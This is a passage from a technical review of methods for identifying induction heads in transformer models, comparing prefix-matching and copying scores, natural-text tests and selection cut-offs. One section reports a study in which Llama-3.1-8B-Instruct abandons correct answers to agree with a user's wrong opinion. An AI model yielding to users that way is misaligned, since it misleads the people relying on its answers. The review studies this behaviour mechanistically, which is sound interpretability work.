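The mean across offsets is the best single number for ranking heads because heads that work at many distances score higher on it, but it depends on which offsets are tested. The fading head ranks below the steady one if most offsets are long and above it if most are short. Spacing the offsets evenly on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable default, but researchers should still report the range they covered.

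The maximum is better for finding every candidate, because it finds heads tuned to one distance, but noise biases it upwards. With 30 offsets and a standard error of 0.03 at each, a head whose true score is the same at every offset would have a maximum about 0.06 above that score. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the best offset on half of the sequences and measuring the score on the other half.

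The range is useful only for heads with a high maximum, since it is zero for both the steady head and the weak one. A practical approach is to select candidates by their maximum, rank them by their mean, and plot the full curves of the highest-ranked heads. For heads in sliding-window layers, the mean should include only offsets that fit inside the window.

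## Which heads score high without being induction heads?

A head that always attends the same distance back can score high on prefix matching without comparing any tokens, but varying the offset in the test reveals this. Other heads pass that test because they attend to the right token, which is B in the sequence A B ... A. They aren't induction heads because they don't also make B more likely to be predicted next.

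The copying score should filter out these heads. The table shows the expected prefix-matching and original copying scores for four types of head.

| What the head does | Prefix-matching score | Effect on the attended token's logit | Original copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches and copies (an induction head) | high | raises it | high |
| Matches and suppresses | high | lowers it | low |
| Matches and writes something else | high | changes it little | low |
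| Copies without matching | low | raises it | high |

Prefix matching can't distinguish the first three types, but it does exclude heads that copy whatever they attend to. These are common enough that the survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists copying heads separately from induction heads.

Real heads can fall between these types. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues examined matched prefixes well but copied much less strongly than their literal-copying head. Even clear induction heads copy imprecisely. In the Redwood Research replication, their OV circuits partly treated tokens with similar meanings as the same.

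### Heads that suppress the matching token

Some heads in large models find the repeated prefix and then make the token that followed it less likely. Olsson and colleagues called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calls them anti-induction heads. The second name is ambiguous because *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" for the duplicate-token pattern, where a head attends to the earlier copy of the current token.

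McDougall and colleagues studied one such head in GPT-2 small, in the second-to-last layer. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. With a predicted token as the query, the key for that same token gets the highest attention logit for 95.7% of the vocabulary. Keeping only these two behaviours preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text.

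A head that suppresses copying can get a high prefix-matching score without using the two-head circuit. At the second A, induction heads in earlier layers already predict B. The suppressing head's query therefore encodes B and matches the key at the earlier B, so the head attends to the position that the score measures. In GPT-2 small, the suppressing head had the highest anti-induction score on repeated random tokens, and it also suppressed copying more than any other head on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with a name.

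Suppressing heads also complicate removal experiments. If the list of top-scoring heads includes some, removing them raises B's logit and partly hides the drop caused by removing the induction heads. Even if the experimenter removes only the induction heads, the suppressing heads have less to suppress and partly compensate. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the correct name in the name task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation.

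McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use RoPE, unlike GPT-2. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traces how it develops in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M ranked the correct name above the repeated one in only 32% of prompts. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses that name put less than 1% of its attention on it.

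Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the fully trained suppressing head into the early model. Across three model sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would have brought. A single head can therefore do much of the suppression in a rotary model. They didn't measure prefix-matching scores, so it's still unknown how many high-scoring heads in large rotary models are suppressors.

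### Heads that encode the task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which output a compact encoding of the task shown by a prompt's examples, such as giving a word's antonym. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much it helped the model give the correct answer.

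One study tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, most of them using rotary position embeddings. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score (the study's name for the prefix-matching score) and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, which means ranks of roughly 50 to 100 in a model with 1,024 heads. Labelling the top 10% of heads as induction heads would therefore include many function-vector heads.

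Some of these heads had been strong induction heads earlier in training. In the seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores at first had induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

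Two explanations have been proposed for function-vector heads with low induction scores. These heads may have replaced induction with a more useful mechanism, or they may still perform induction alongside other functions, which spreads their attention and lowers the score. The first explanation doesn't account for heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal. A copying score could help decide between the explanations, because a head that still raises the logit of the matching token whenever it attends to that token probably still performs induction.

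Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter for learning from examples by replacing the outputs of 1% to 20% of each model's heads with averages. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

| Heads removed | Heads kept | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest induction scores | no restriction | larger drop than for random heads |
| Highest function-vector scores | no restriction | larger drop than for induction heads |
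| Highest induction scores | top 2% by function-vector score | about the same as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Highest function-vector scores | top 2% by induction score | still a large drop |

Most of the apparent effect of induction heads in the larger models therefore came from heads that also scored high as function-vector heads. The other induction heads may still contribute. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

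These results make it harder to interpret the removal experiments of Crosbie and Shutova, who chose heads by prefix matching and didn't check which of them encoded the task. Some of the damage they attributed to the loss of induction may have come from removing heads that encoded the task.

### Is prefix matching enough?

Crosbie and Shutova argue that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify induction heads, because Bansal and colleagues found that even unimportant heads copy. Doan and colleagues make the same argument, writing that copying is spread across nearly all heads and that a high prefix-matching score alone "robustly flags" induction heads. However, Crosbie and Shutova add in a footnote that the score is a proxy, and that identifying a true induction head requires checking its mechanism.

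The copying score is a poor test on its own, but it could still be useful as a second test. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 600 copy and 40 match prefixes, and 30 of those 40 copy. The copying score alone would flag 600 heads. Prefix matching alone would flag 40, including ten that don't copy, and using both would leave the correct 30. The second test is useful because it removes those ten, however many of the other 960 heads copy. Bansal and colleagues used both scores and described only heads that can both match prefixes and copy as plausible induction heads.

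Crosbie and Shutova's experiments suggest that high-scoring heads do more than induction. The table compares removing the top 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads with blocking only their induction pattern. Besides the repetition and word-pair tasks, it covers two more letter patterns, recursion (A B B B) and centre-embedding (G L O L G). Each number is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt.

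| Task | Heads removed | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 39.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 |
| Recursion | 38.6 | 32.6 | 6.9 |
| Centre-embedding | 29.7 | 28.1 | 8.9 |
| Word pairs, first set | 30.0 | 17.2 | 1.1 |
| Word pairs, second set | 32.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 |

Blocking the pattern did 82% to 95% as much damage as removing the heads on the letter tasks, but only 57% as much on the word pairs. The remaining damage may come from losing other functions of these heads, or the blocking may have missed some of the relevant tokens.

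*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates which training examples most strengthen a particular induction head, then adds copies of those examples and retrains the model. The main version of the estimate measures the head's behaviour by its direct contribution to the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences, which depends on both what the head attends to and what it writes. An alternative version uses only the prefix-matching score, which depends on the head's queries and keys. The examples selected using this score were less effective at promoting the induction head.

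This suggests that the attention pattern does not capture something important about how induction develops. However, the experiment compares ways of choosing training data, not ways of labelling heads, and the retrained models had at most 160 million parameters.

The same study also found that attention was a good guide to what the strongest induction head in Pythia-14M did. It tested the head on random sequences containing A B C, a gap, and then A B again. Removing the head lowered the logit of C, and the drop closely followed the head's prefix-matching score during training. Adding or deleting influential training examples affected both measures in the same way. But a false positive was least likely for this head, because it was the clearest induction head in a six-layer model.

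Prefix matching alone is probably good enough for choosing a group of heads to remove, since a few wrong choices would rarely change the result, but it isn't enough to show that any particular head is an induction head.

### Why the original copying score is weak in deep models

The original copying score measures heads on random tokens that don't repeat. An induction head has no match in such a sequence, so the score reflects what the head writes when it attends to something else. A suppressing head also has little to suppress, because the model can't confidently predict any of the tokens.

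More seriously, the copying score covers only the direct path from the head to the output. The head with the highest prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B is in layer 15 of 32, so many later layers can use, change or cancel what it writes. A head could have a low copying score but still make B more likely by writing information that a later layer turns into a prediction of B. Another head could have a high score even though a later head cancels its effect.

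The direct path is a better approximation for heads near the end of the model. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppressing head in GPT-2 small, which has only one layer after it, affected the model's loss mostly through its direct path to the output.

The score also depends on how the experimenter handles normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the final residual-stream vector to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The rescaling multiplies a head's contributions to all logits at a position by the same factor, so it cancels out of any ratio between them, but the gains don't.

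For example, if the residual stream has two dimensions, a head writes (1, 1), and the unembedding vectors of B and C are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head seems to raise both logits by 1 when the gains are ignored. With gains of 0.5 and 2, it raises B by 0.5 and C by 2, so B's share of the increase falls from a half to a fifth. Code that multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix should include the gains. Gemma 2 needs another correction because it also normalises each attention layer's combined output before adding it to the residual stream.

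### A copying score for the repeated sequence

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* solves some of these problems by measuring copying on the same input as prefix matching, with 50 random tokens per copy. At each position in the second copy, it computes the head's direct contribution c to the logit of the correct next token, t. It then compares this with the contributions to 512 random tokens that don't appear in the sequence:

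$$z = \frac{c(t) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 512 contributions. If a head adds 0.6 to the correct token's logit, and its contributions to the other tokens have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then z is 5. If it lowers the correct token's logit by 0.4, z is −5. Unlike the original score, this measure can therefore distinguish a suppressing head from one that writes something unrelated.

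Doubling the head's output doubles every contribution and leaves z the same. This makes heads with outputs of different sizes comparable, but it also lets a head with a negligible output score high. A head that attends evenly to the whole context and copies everything can also score high, because it raises the correct token above the absent tokens used for comparison, even though it raises the wrong tokens in the sequence just as much. Comparing the correct token with the other 49 would reveal this. Using the prefix-matching score as well would exclude such a head.

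The researchers needed both scores to rule out induction as a simple explanation of their main result. They studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user states a wrong one. The user might write "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins with "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would continue this with B. The researchers found ten "opinion heads" in the first half of the model that seemed to carry the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with outputs from a prompt without the opinion reduced the rate of wrong agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

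A head counted as an induction head if it was above the 95th percentile on both the prefix-matching and copying scores. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none was an opinion head. All ten opinion heads had copying scores near zero.

The copying result is weaker evidence than it seems. The study argues that opinion heads write a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later layers turn into the answer. It also finds that multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix doesn't reveal the answer until layer 17, after all the opinion heads. A measure of direct contributions would therefore give these heads a score near zero even though they strongly affect the answer. The same could happen to an early induction head that affects the output through later layers.

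A separate experiment provides better evidence. The user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so a head that copies tokens had none of the answer's words to copy. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were still the same as before, and the early heads' effects in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.86.

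About 51 heads are above the 95th percentile on each score, and seven are above it on both. If the scores were unrelated, only two or three would pass both by chance. Still, about 44 of the 51 best prefix matchers missed the copying cutoff, so prefix matching alone may not be enough to identify an induction head. Some of these heads may suppress the matching token or write something else. Others may copy indirectly or too weakly to qualify.

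A negative z-score is therefore good evidence that a head directly opposes copying, but a score near zero doesn't show what the head does. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the head reads and measure the effect on the model's final output. Dahiya and Blondin did this for their copying heads in the name task. They replaced the heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had the other name there. In all four models they tested, the heads then supported the substituted name instead of the original.

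The same method would work on repeated random tokens. The experimenter would replace the first B with another token, D, run the model, and save the head's value vector at that position. Inserting this vector into the original run changes what the head reads without changing where it attends. If D then becomes more likely and B less likely, the head copies, directly or through later layers. This takes an extra run for each head, so it is most practical for heads that already have high prefix-matching scores. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also uses interventions instead of attention to find copying heads, including heads that copy whole words or concepts.

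## Do random tokens and natural text pick out the same heads?

Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude heads that merely attend to plausible next words. In an article that mentions "New York" and later repeats "New", one head might attend to the earlier "York" because it came after "New" in the article, while another might do so because the model learned in training that "York" often follows "New". Both heads would get the same prefix-matching score.

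Random tokens don't rule out every kind of guess, because the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small can still find B from the predictions of earlier heads. They are also unlike the training data, and a repeated block of them soon produces much longer matches than ordinary text usually does.

The evidence so far suggests that many of the strongest heads on random tokens also matter on natural text. But testing on a long repeated block of random tokens exaggerates how strongly a head responds to a single repeated pair, and it misses heads that copy whole words.

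### How longer matches raise the score

Oskin includes the current token in the match length, so the basic pattern A B ... A has a match length of one, and X A B ... X A has a match length of two. In a test with two copies of 50 random tokens, the match grows by one with each token of the second copy. The 49 weights in the score have match lengths of 1 to 49, so only the first measures the response to a single matching token.

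To see how much this matters, Oskin measured attention in Mistral-7B on passages from novels. The table gives the attention on a token that followed a match, divided by the head's mean attention at the same distance, so a value of 1 means no preference. The first row averages all heads, weighted by each head's attention to tokens other than sinks.

| Heads | One-token match | Two-token match | Three or more |
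|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for a one-token match, 101 had a ratio at least 1.5 times higher for longer matches. The ratio stayed about the same for five heads and fell for one. The pooled ratio more than doubled when the match grew from one token to two, but rose by only about a fifth after that.

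The first head in layer 18 shows how this could affect a score. If there are 100 keys and the match gets 20.7 times as much attention as each of the other 99, it receives 0.17 of the total. With a ratio of 176.3 it receives 0.64, and with 147.0 it receives 0.60. Averaged over match lengths from 1 to 49, the head would score 0.59, more than three times its response to a single pair.

This is only an illustration, because the ratios come from novels. One-token matches in novels probably often involve common words such as "the", and what followed such a word earlier is a poor guide to what follows it now. So a head may respond more strongly to a single rare token than the first column suggests. But a high score on a long block shows only that the head responds to long matches, and its response to a single pair could be much weaker.

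### One pair among random tokens

An informal experiment with a two-layer attention-only model measured that response directly by repeating only one pair. Each sequence had ten random tokens, then A B, ten more random tokens, and A again. For comparison, the experimenter shuffled every token except the last, so that B almost never followed A.

Keeping the pair intact raised the log-odds of B for almost all the tokens tested, so induction in this model didn't need a long match. The size of the effect varied widely between tokens. Tokens with vectors similar to B's also became more likely, and the effect on them was roughly halfway between the effect on B and the effect on random tokens.

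In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested single pairs on larger models, using 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. B was the top prediction in 16.1% of sequences for a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, 4.05% for Pythia-1B and 1.0% for OLMo-1B. These rates are far above chance, since Xu drew the tokens from a pool of about 10,000, but the models usually failed to predict B.

The heads may still have found B, since a model could reasonably give it a low probability after only one repeated pair. In both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, removing three heads that attended strongly to B cut the accuracy to 0.25% or less.

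An experimenter can correct for match length without natural text by including very short copies in the offset-varied test. A two-token copy gives one weight with a match length of one, a three-token copy adds a weight with a match length of two, and so on. The experimenter could then plot each head's score against match length at any chosen distance.

### Evidence that the two inputs agree

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* compared random and well-formed inputs directly in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that also processes speech. In the well-formed prompts, the model had to turn a written sentence into speech after seeing two examples. For each repeated token, the researchers recorded the attention on the token that followed its earlier occurrence, with the attention on a randomly chosen earlier token as a baseline.

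They report a similar distribution of scores across heads for both kinds of input, but give no correlation and don't count how many heads rank highly on both. The distributions can be similar even if different heads score highest on each kind of input. Within the well-formed prompts, for example, half of the 50 highest-scoring heads on speech tokens were not among the 50 highest on text tokens. The prompts were also more repetitive than ordinary prose, since each one used the same markers several times.

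The heads chosen on these prompts mattered for the task. Setting the outputs of either set of top 50 heads to zero greatly reduced performance, while doing the same to 50 random heads had only a small effect.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first identified heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences about two people with the right name, then tested the model on 100 random tokens shown twice. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (the layer, then the head), which act as induction heads in the sentences, were in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy the correct name in the sentences, were too, so the random-token test found all four heads but couldn't distinguish their roles.

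*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports similar evidence from a rotary model, Llama-2-7B. It examined induction heads on sentences that repeat an item from an earlier list of alternatives. The heads attended to the earlier mention, but showed no such attention in control sentences. The attention was strongest when the wording matched fully. The study took its heads from earlier work that ranked them by their causal effect on copying, so it doesn't show how well prefix-matching scores would have selected them.

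Xu tested whether heads found on random tokens affect predictions on natural text. The single-pair test had identified four heads in OLMoE, a model with 1 billion active parameters. Xu removed these heads while running the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the effect only where the next token had already appeared in the context. Removing them affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much.

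This is good evidence that the four heads are useful on real text. But Xu didn't search for heads using natural text, so the experiment can't show how many others the random-token test missed.

### Heads that need more than random tokens

A researcher who had worked at Redwood Research reported that tests on repeated random tokens may miss some induction heads in GPT-2 small. The researcher replaced the distant context in a head's input with text from another document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on the distant context but scored low on repeated random tokens. It isn't clear what these heads do, so they may not perform induction.

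Heads that copy whole words are a clearer case. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* calls them concept induction heads, as distinct from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head about to copy the word attends to "w", while a concept induction head attends to "wing", where the model has information about the whole word.

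The researchers tested for both kinds in four steps:

1. They showed the model a list of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the list and stopped after "w".
2. They made a second prompt in which different random tokens replaced everything before the repeat, so there was nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output at the last token before "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second.
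4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

The average rise over 1,024 names and other concepts is the head's concept-copying score. Since the inserted output comes from the position before "w", a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word. For the token-copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

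Single heads had tiny effects. The highest concept-copying score in Llama-2-7B was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and it was roughly ten times the second-highest. Even so, token copying had a correlation of 0.63 with the prefix-matching score, which means that prefix matching accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying. Concept copying had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the word's last token. These attention scores weight each token by the length of its value vector, which reduces the influence of the attention sink.

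The two copying scores were negatively correlated in three of the four models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. A list of the best token copiers would therefore miss most of the best concept copiers.

The researchers then replaced the output of each of the top heads of each kind with that head's average output. Each prompt contained a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which either repeated the words or gave a translation, synonym or antonym of each. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

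| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | large drop | little effect |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | little effect | large drop |

Removing either kind of head did not stop English words from being copied, because the other kind can copy them too. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

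Random tokens rarely form words, so the standard test gives concept heads almost nothing to copy. Concept heads attend to the end of the word instead of the next token, so they aren't induction heads under the strict definition. Leaving them out is a mistake only if the list is supposed to include every head that helps continue repeated text.

Natural text can also affect which earlier occurrence of the current word a head attends to. Oskin selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B that attend to distant content, and predicted the next word by copying the word that followed the occurrence they attended to. In about 10% of cases, this gave the model's top prediction when copying from the longest match did not. The word before that occurrence usually differed from the word before the current one. For example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant", from a different phrase hundreds of tokens earlier.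 Where they attend seems to depend partly on scene or subject, which random tokens don't have.

### High scores that matter less on natural text

Some heads respond strongly to repeated blocks but do little that is unusual on ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicted each head's output in GPT-2 small from its average attention between different tokens, then measured how far the actual output departed from the prediction. On ordinary web text, the induction heads' departures were in the lowest third. When the same text appeared twice, the departures of heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 increased the most among all 144 heads.

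Match length may explain part of this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that head 5.1 mainly responds to long matches, while head 5.5 also works with short ones. The standard test uses almost only long matches, so it would not show this difference.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the heads show little activity on natural text because it rarely contains the repetition they respond to. But Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, found that 31.7% of their 40 billion training tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context. The two claims are compatible if many of these repeated pairs are common phrases such as "of the", which a model can predict without copying.

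Şahin and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on those tokens, which removed most of the reward for copying. A little remained because the rule for excluding tokens missed near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space. Some heads still did prefix matching on repeated random tokens. The ten highest-scoring heads averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in a normally trained model. On the same sequences, six of these ten heads lowered the probability of the correct token. Heads can therefore develop the prefix-matching attention pattern even when training barely rewards copying.

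### How to build a natural-text test

A natural-text test needs a new way to exclude heads that attend to plausible words. The simplest is to change the earlier text so that the match disappears but the target stays. A test could have these steps:

1. At each position, find every earlier occurrence of the current token. The token after each occurrence is a target.
2. Record the match length, the offset, and whether the target is also the token that actually comes next.
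3. Record the head's attention to the target.
4. Replace the earlier occurrence of the current token with a different token of the same kind, run the model again, and record the attention to the same target.
5. Average the difference separately for each range of offsets and each match length.

In the passage "Mara Voss sold the red boat. Later the buyer told Mara Voss that most of the red paint was wet.", five positions repeat an earlier token and have a next token to check. For simplicity, each word and full stop counts as one token. The "the" in "the red paint" has two targets because "the" has occurred twice before.

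| Attending from | Target | Match length | Offset | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (before "buyer") | red | 1 | 4 | buyer |
| Mara | **Voss** | 1 | 10 | **Voss** |
| Voss | sold | 2 | 10 | that |
| the (before "red paint") | **red** | 1 | 12 | **red** |
| the (before "red paint") | buyer | 1 | 7 | red |
| red | boat | 2 | 12 | paint |

The earlier successor recurs only in the two bold rows. The model computes attention weights without access to the next token, so a head that only matches prefixes should attend to its targets equally in bold and non-bold rows with the same match length and offset. A head that attends more when the successor recurs probably also uses the wider context to predict the likely continuation.

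Low attention where the successor doesn't recur is therefore not necessarily a failure. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues studied a component of the attention output that activates when induction predicts "board" as the next token. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where "board" had followed the current token earlier but the component stayed inactive. They checked all 68 by hand, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction each time, often because the text contained a stronger match for another token.

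Replacing the first "Mara" with "Nina" removes the match for the second "Mara" but leaves "Voss" in the same place. If a head's attention to "Voss" falls from 0.30 to 0.05, most of that attention depended on the match. In log-odds, the drop is ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.1. If the attention stays at 0.30, the head attends to "Voss" for some other reason, perhaps because "Voss" is a surname. The offset and the number of competing tokens are the same in both runs, so neither RoPE nor dilution can cause a drop by itself.

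The speech study's baseline is easier to compute because it needs only one run, but a random earlier token is usually at a different distance from the target. Oskin avoids this problem by comparing with the head's average at the same distance. This comparison doesn't control for plausibility, though, since likely next words may attract attention wherever they appear.

Measuring how removing an induction head affects predictions also requires controlling for words the model can predict without copying. If a passage repeats "New York", for example, the model could predict the second "York" just from "New", so removing the head might change little. An experimenter can check for this by hiding the earlier mention and measuring the probability the model still assigns to the word. Keeping only words below, say, 5% would leave the cases where copying matters most.

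Xu's OpenWebText filter is much looser, requiring only that the next token has appeared earlier, not that it followed the current token. In the example passage, it would select six positions, including "told" before "Mara" and "of" before "the". Induction gives the right answer at only two of the six. Şahin and colleagues' rule selects exactly those two because it requires the whole pair to recur. Results from the looser filter can still show that heads matter for predicting repeated tokens, but not that they work by prefix matching.

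*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) measured four heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. They gave repeated tokens 51 to 146 times as much attention as other tokens on specially constructed text, but only 15 to 54 times as much on Wikipedia articles. The study attributes the difference to words such as "the" and "of", which repeat often but carry little information. These words could also lower an induction score, so they should be averaged separately.

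The score should also be an average over only the positions that have a target. The speech study divided by the total number of speech or text tokens, so text with fewer repetitions would give every head a lower score. This doesn't change how heads rank within one set of prompts, but the study's scores aren't comparable with those from the random-token test, where every measured position has a target.

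Natural text contains many short matches. *The Anxiety of Influence* found 35,998 pairs of repeated tokens in 761 passages of at most 256 tokens, or about 47 per passage. Long matches at long distances are probably much rarer, so averaging scores over them requires more text. Splitting the set of documents in half and scoring each half would show how much the ranking changes by chance. If the two halves' rankings agree much better with each other than with the random-token ranking, chance doesn't explain the difference between natural text and random tokens.

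## Where should the cut-off between induction heads and other heads be set?

Identifying induction heads from prefix-matching and copying scores requires a cut-off. Heads lie on a continuum, so the scores rarely have an obvious gap where it could go. Researchers use several rules, and two of them can give counts of induction heads that differ by a factor of three for the same model.

### The rules in use

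The simplest rule is a fixed score. Crosbie and Shutova used 0.3 when they counted the high-scoring heads of Llama-3-8B. But a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing in every test, even when the tests use the same kind of input. When the input is four copies of a sequence, for example, averaging the matching attention weights instead of summing them halves every score.

Other studies take a fixed number of top-ranked heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* takes 50. Fedorchenko and Alumäe take ten. They studied speech recognisers in which a small trained network converts audio into input for a frozen language model, and they blocked the ten heads from attending to the speech. The table shows the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong, as a range over three training runs.

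| Language model | Share of heads blocked | No heads blocked | Top ten blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | about 5% | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5% | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 1.2% | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The top ten heads clearly matter in all three models. But Gemma may not depend on induction more than the others do, because blocking ten heads blocked three to four times as large a share of its heads. Selecting a fixed percentage of heads avoids this problem, and Fedorchenko and Alumäe used 3% in another experiment. However, this requires assuming that the same share of heads performs induction in every model.

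*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* requires a head to be above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and its z-scored copying measure. The number of heads that qualify can therefore vary between models, from none to 5% of a model's heads.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, let the shape of the distribution influence the cut-off. They sort the scores from highest to lowest, draw a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last, and find the rank where the curve is furthest from the line. This rank is the elbow, and they search for it only among the top 20% of heads. If K₀.₁ and K₀.₃ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3, the rule selects the top

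$$K = \max\bigl(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\,K_{0.1}),\;K_{0.3}\bigr)$$

heads. It therefore always includes heads above 0.3 and never includes heads below 0.1. The elbow only decides what happens in between.

The rule selected 24 to 26 heads across six fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small, but 15 to 61 across six versions of Llama-2-7B. The two extremes came from versions trained on different question-answering datasets. The version with 15 selected heads had at most 15 scoring above 0.3, and the version with 61 had at least 61 scoring above 0.1. Two versions with almost identical scores could fit these descriptions, so the difference in counts may reflect a shift in the elbow more than a change in the heads.

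### Applying the rules to one list

Suppose a model has 100 heads. The twelve highest prefix-matching scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and the other 88 all score 0.02. Three of the top five heads by prefix-matching score are also in the top five by copying score.

The elbow is the rank where the score curve falls furthest below a straight line from 0.95 at rank 1 to 0.02 at rank 20. This is rank 8, where the line is at 0.61 and the score is 0.16. Nine heads score above 0.1 and five score above 0.3, so the rule selects max(min(8, 9), 5) = 8 heads.

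The table also shows the effect of halving every prefix-matching score, as the other way of averaging would. The model in the last column has no induction heads, and all its scores are between 0.01 and 0.05.

| Rule | Original scores | Scores halved | No induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Top 3% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Above the 95th percentile on both scores | 3 | 3 | usually 0 |
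| Elbow with bounds at 0.1 and 0.3 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The main advantage of rank-based rules is that halving every head's score doesn't change which heads they select. Their main weakness is that a top-k rule always selects k heads, even when the model has no induction heads. For example, a top-10 rule would label ten heads as induction heads in a model with random weights.

Requiring a head to have both a high prefix-matching score and a high copying score helps separate induction heads from other heads, but less so in a large model, where two or three of 1,024 heads would pass by chance even if the scores were unrelated.

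The elbow also depends on where the line ends, which the description of the rule doesn't specify. If the line ends at the last of the 100 heads instead of the 20th, the elbow moves to rank 13, and the bound at 0.1 reduces the selection to nine heads.

### How high can a score get by luck?

When a context has few tokens, even a head that doesn't perform induction can place a lot of its attention on the correct one. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) encountered this problem when they trained small models on contexts of only 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The models' prefix-matching scores were fairly high and hardly changed during training.

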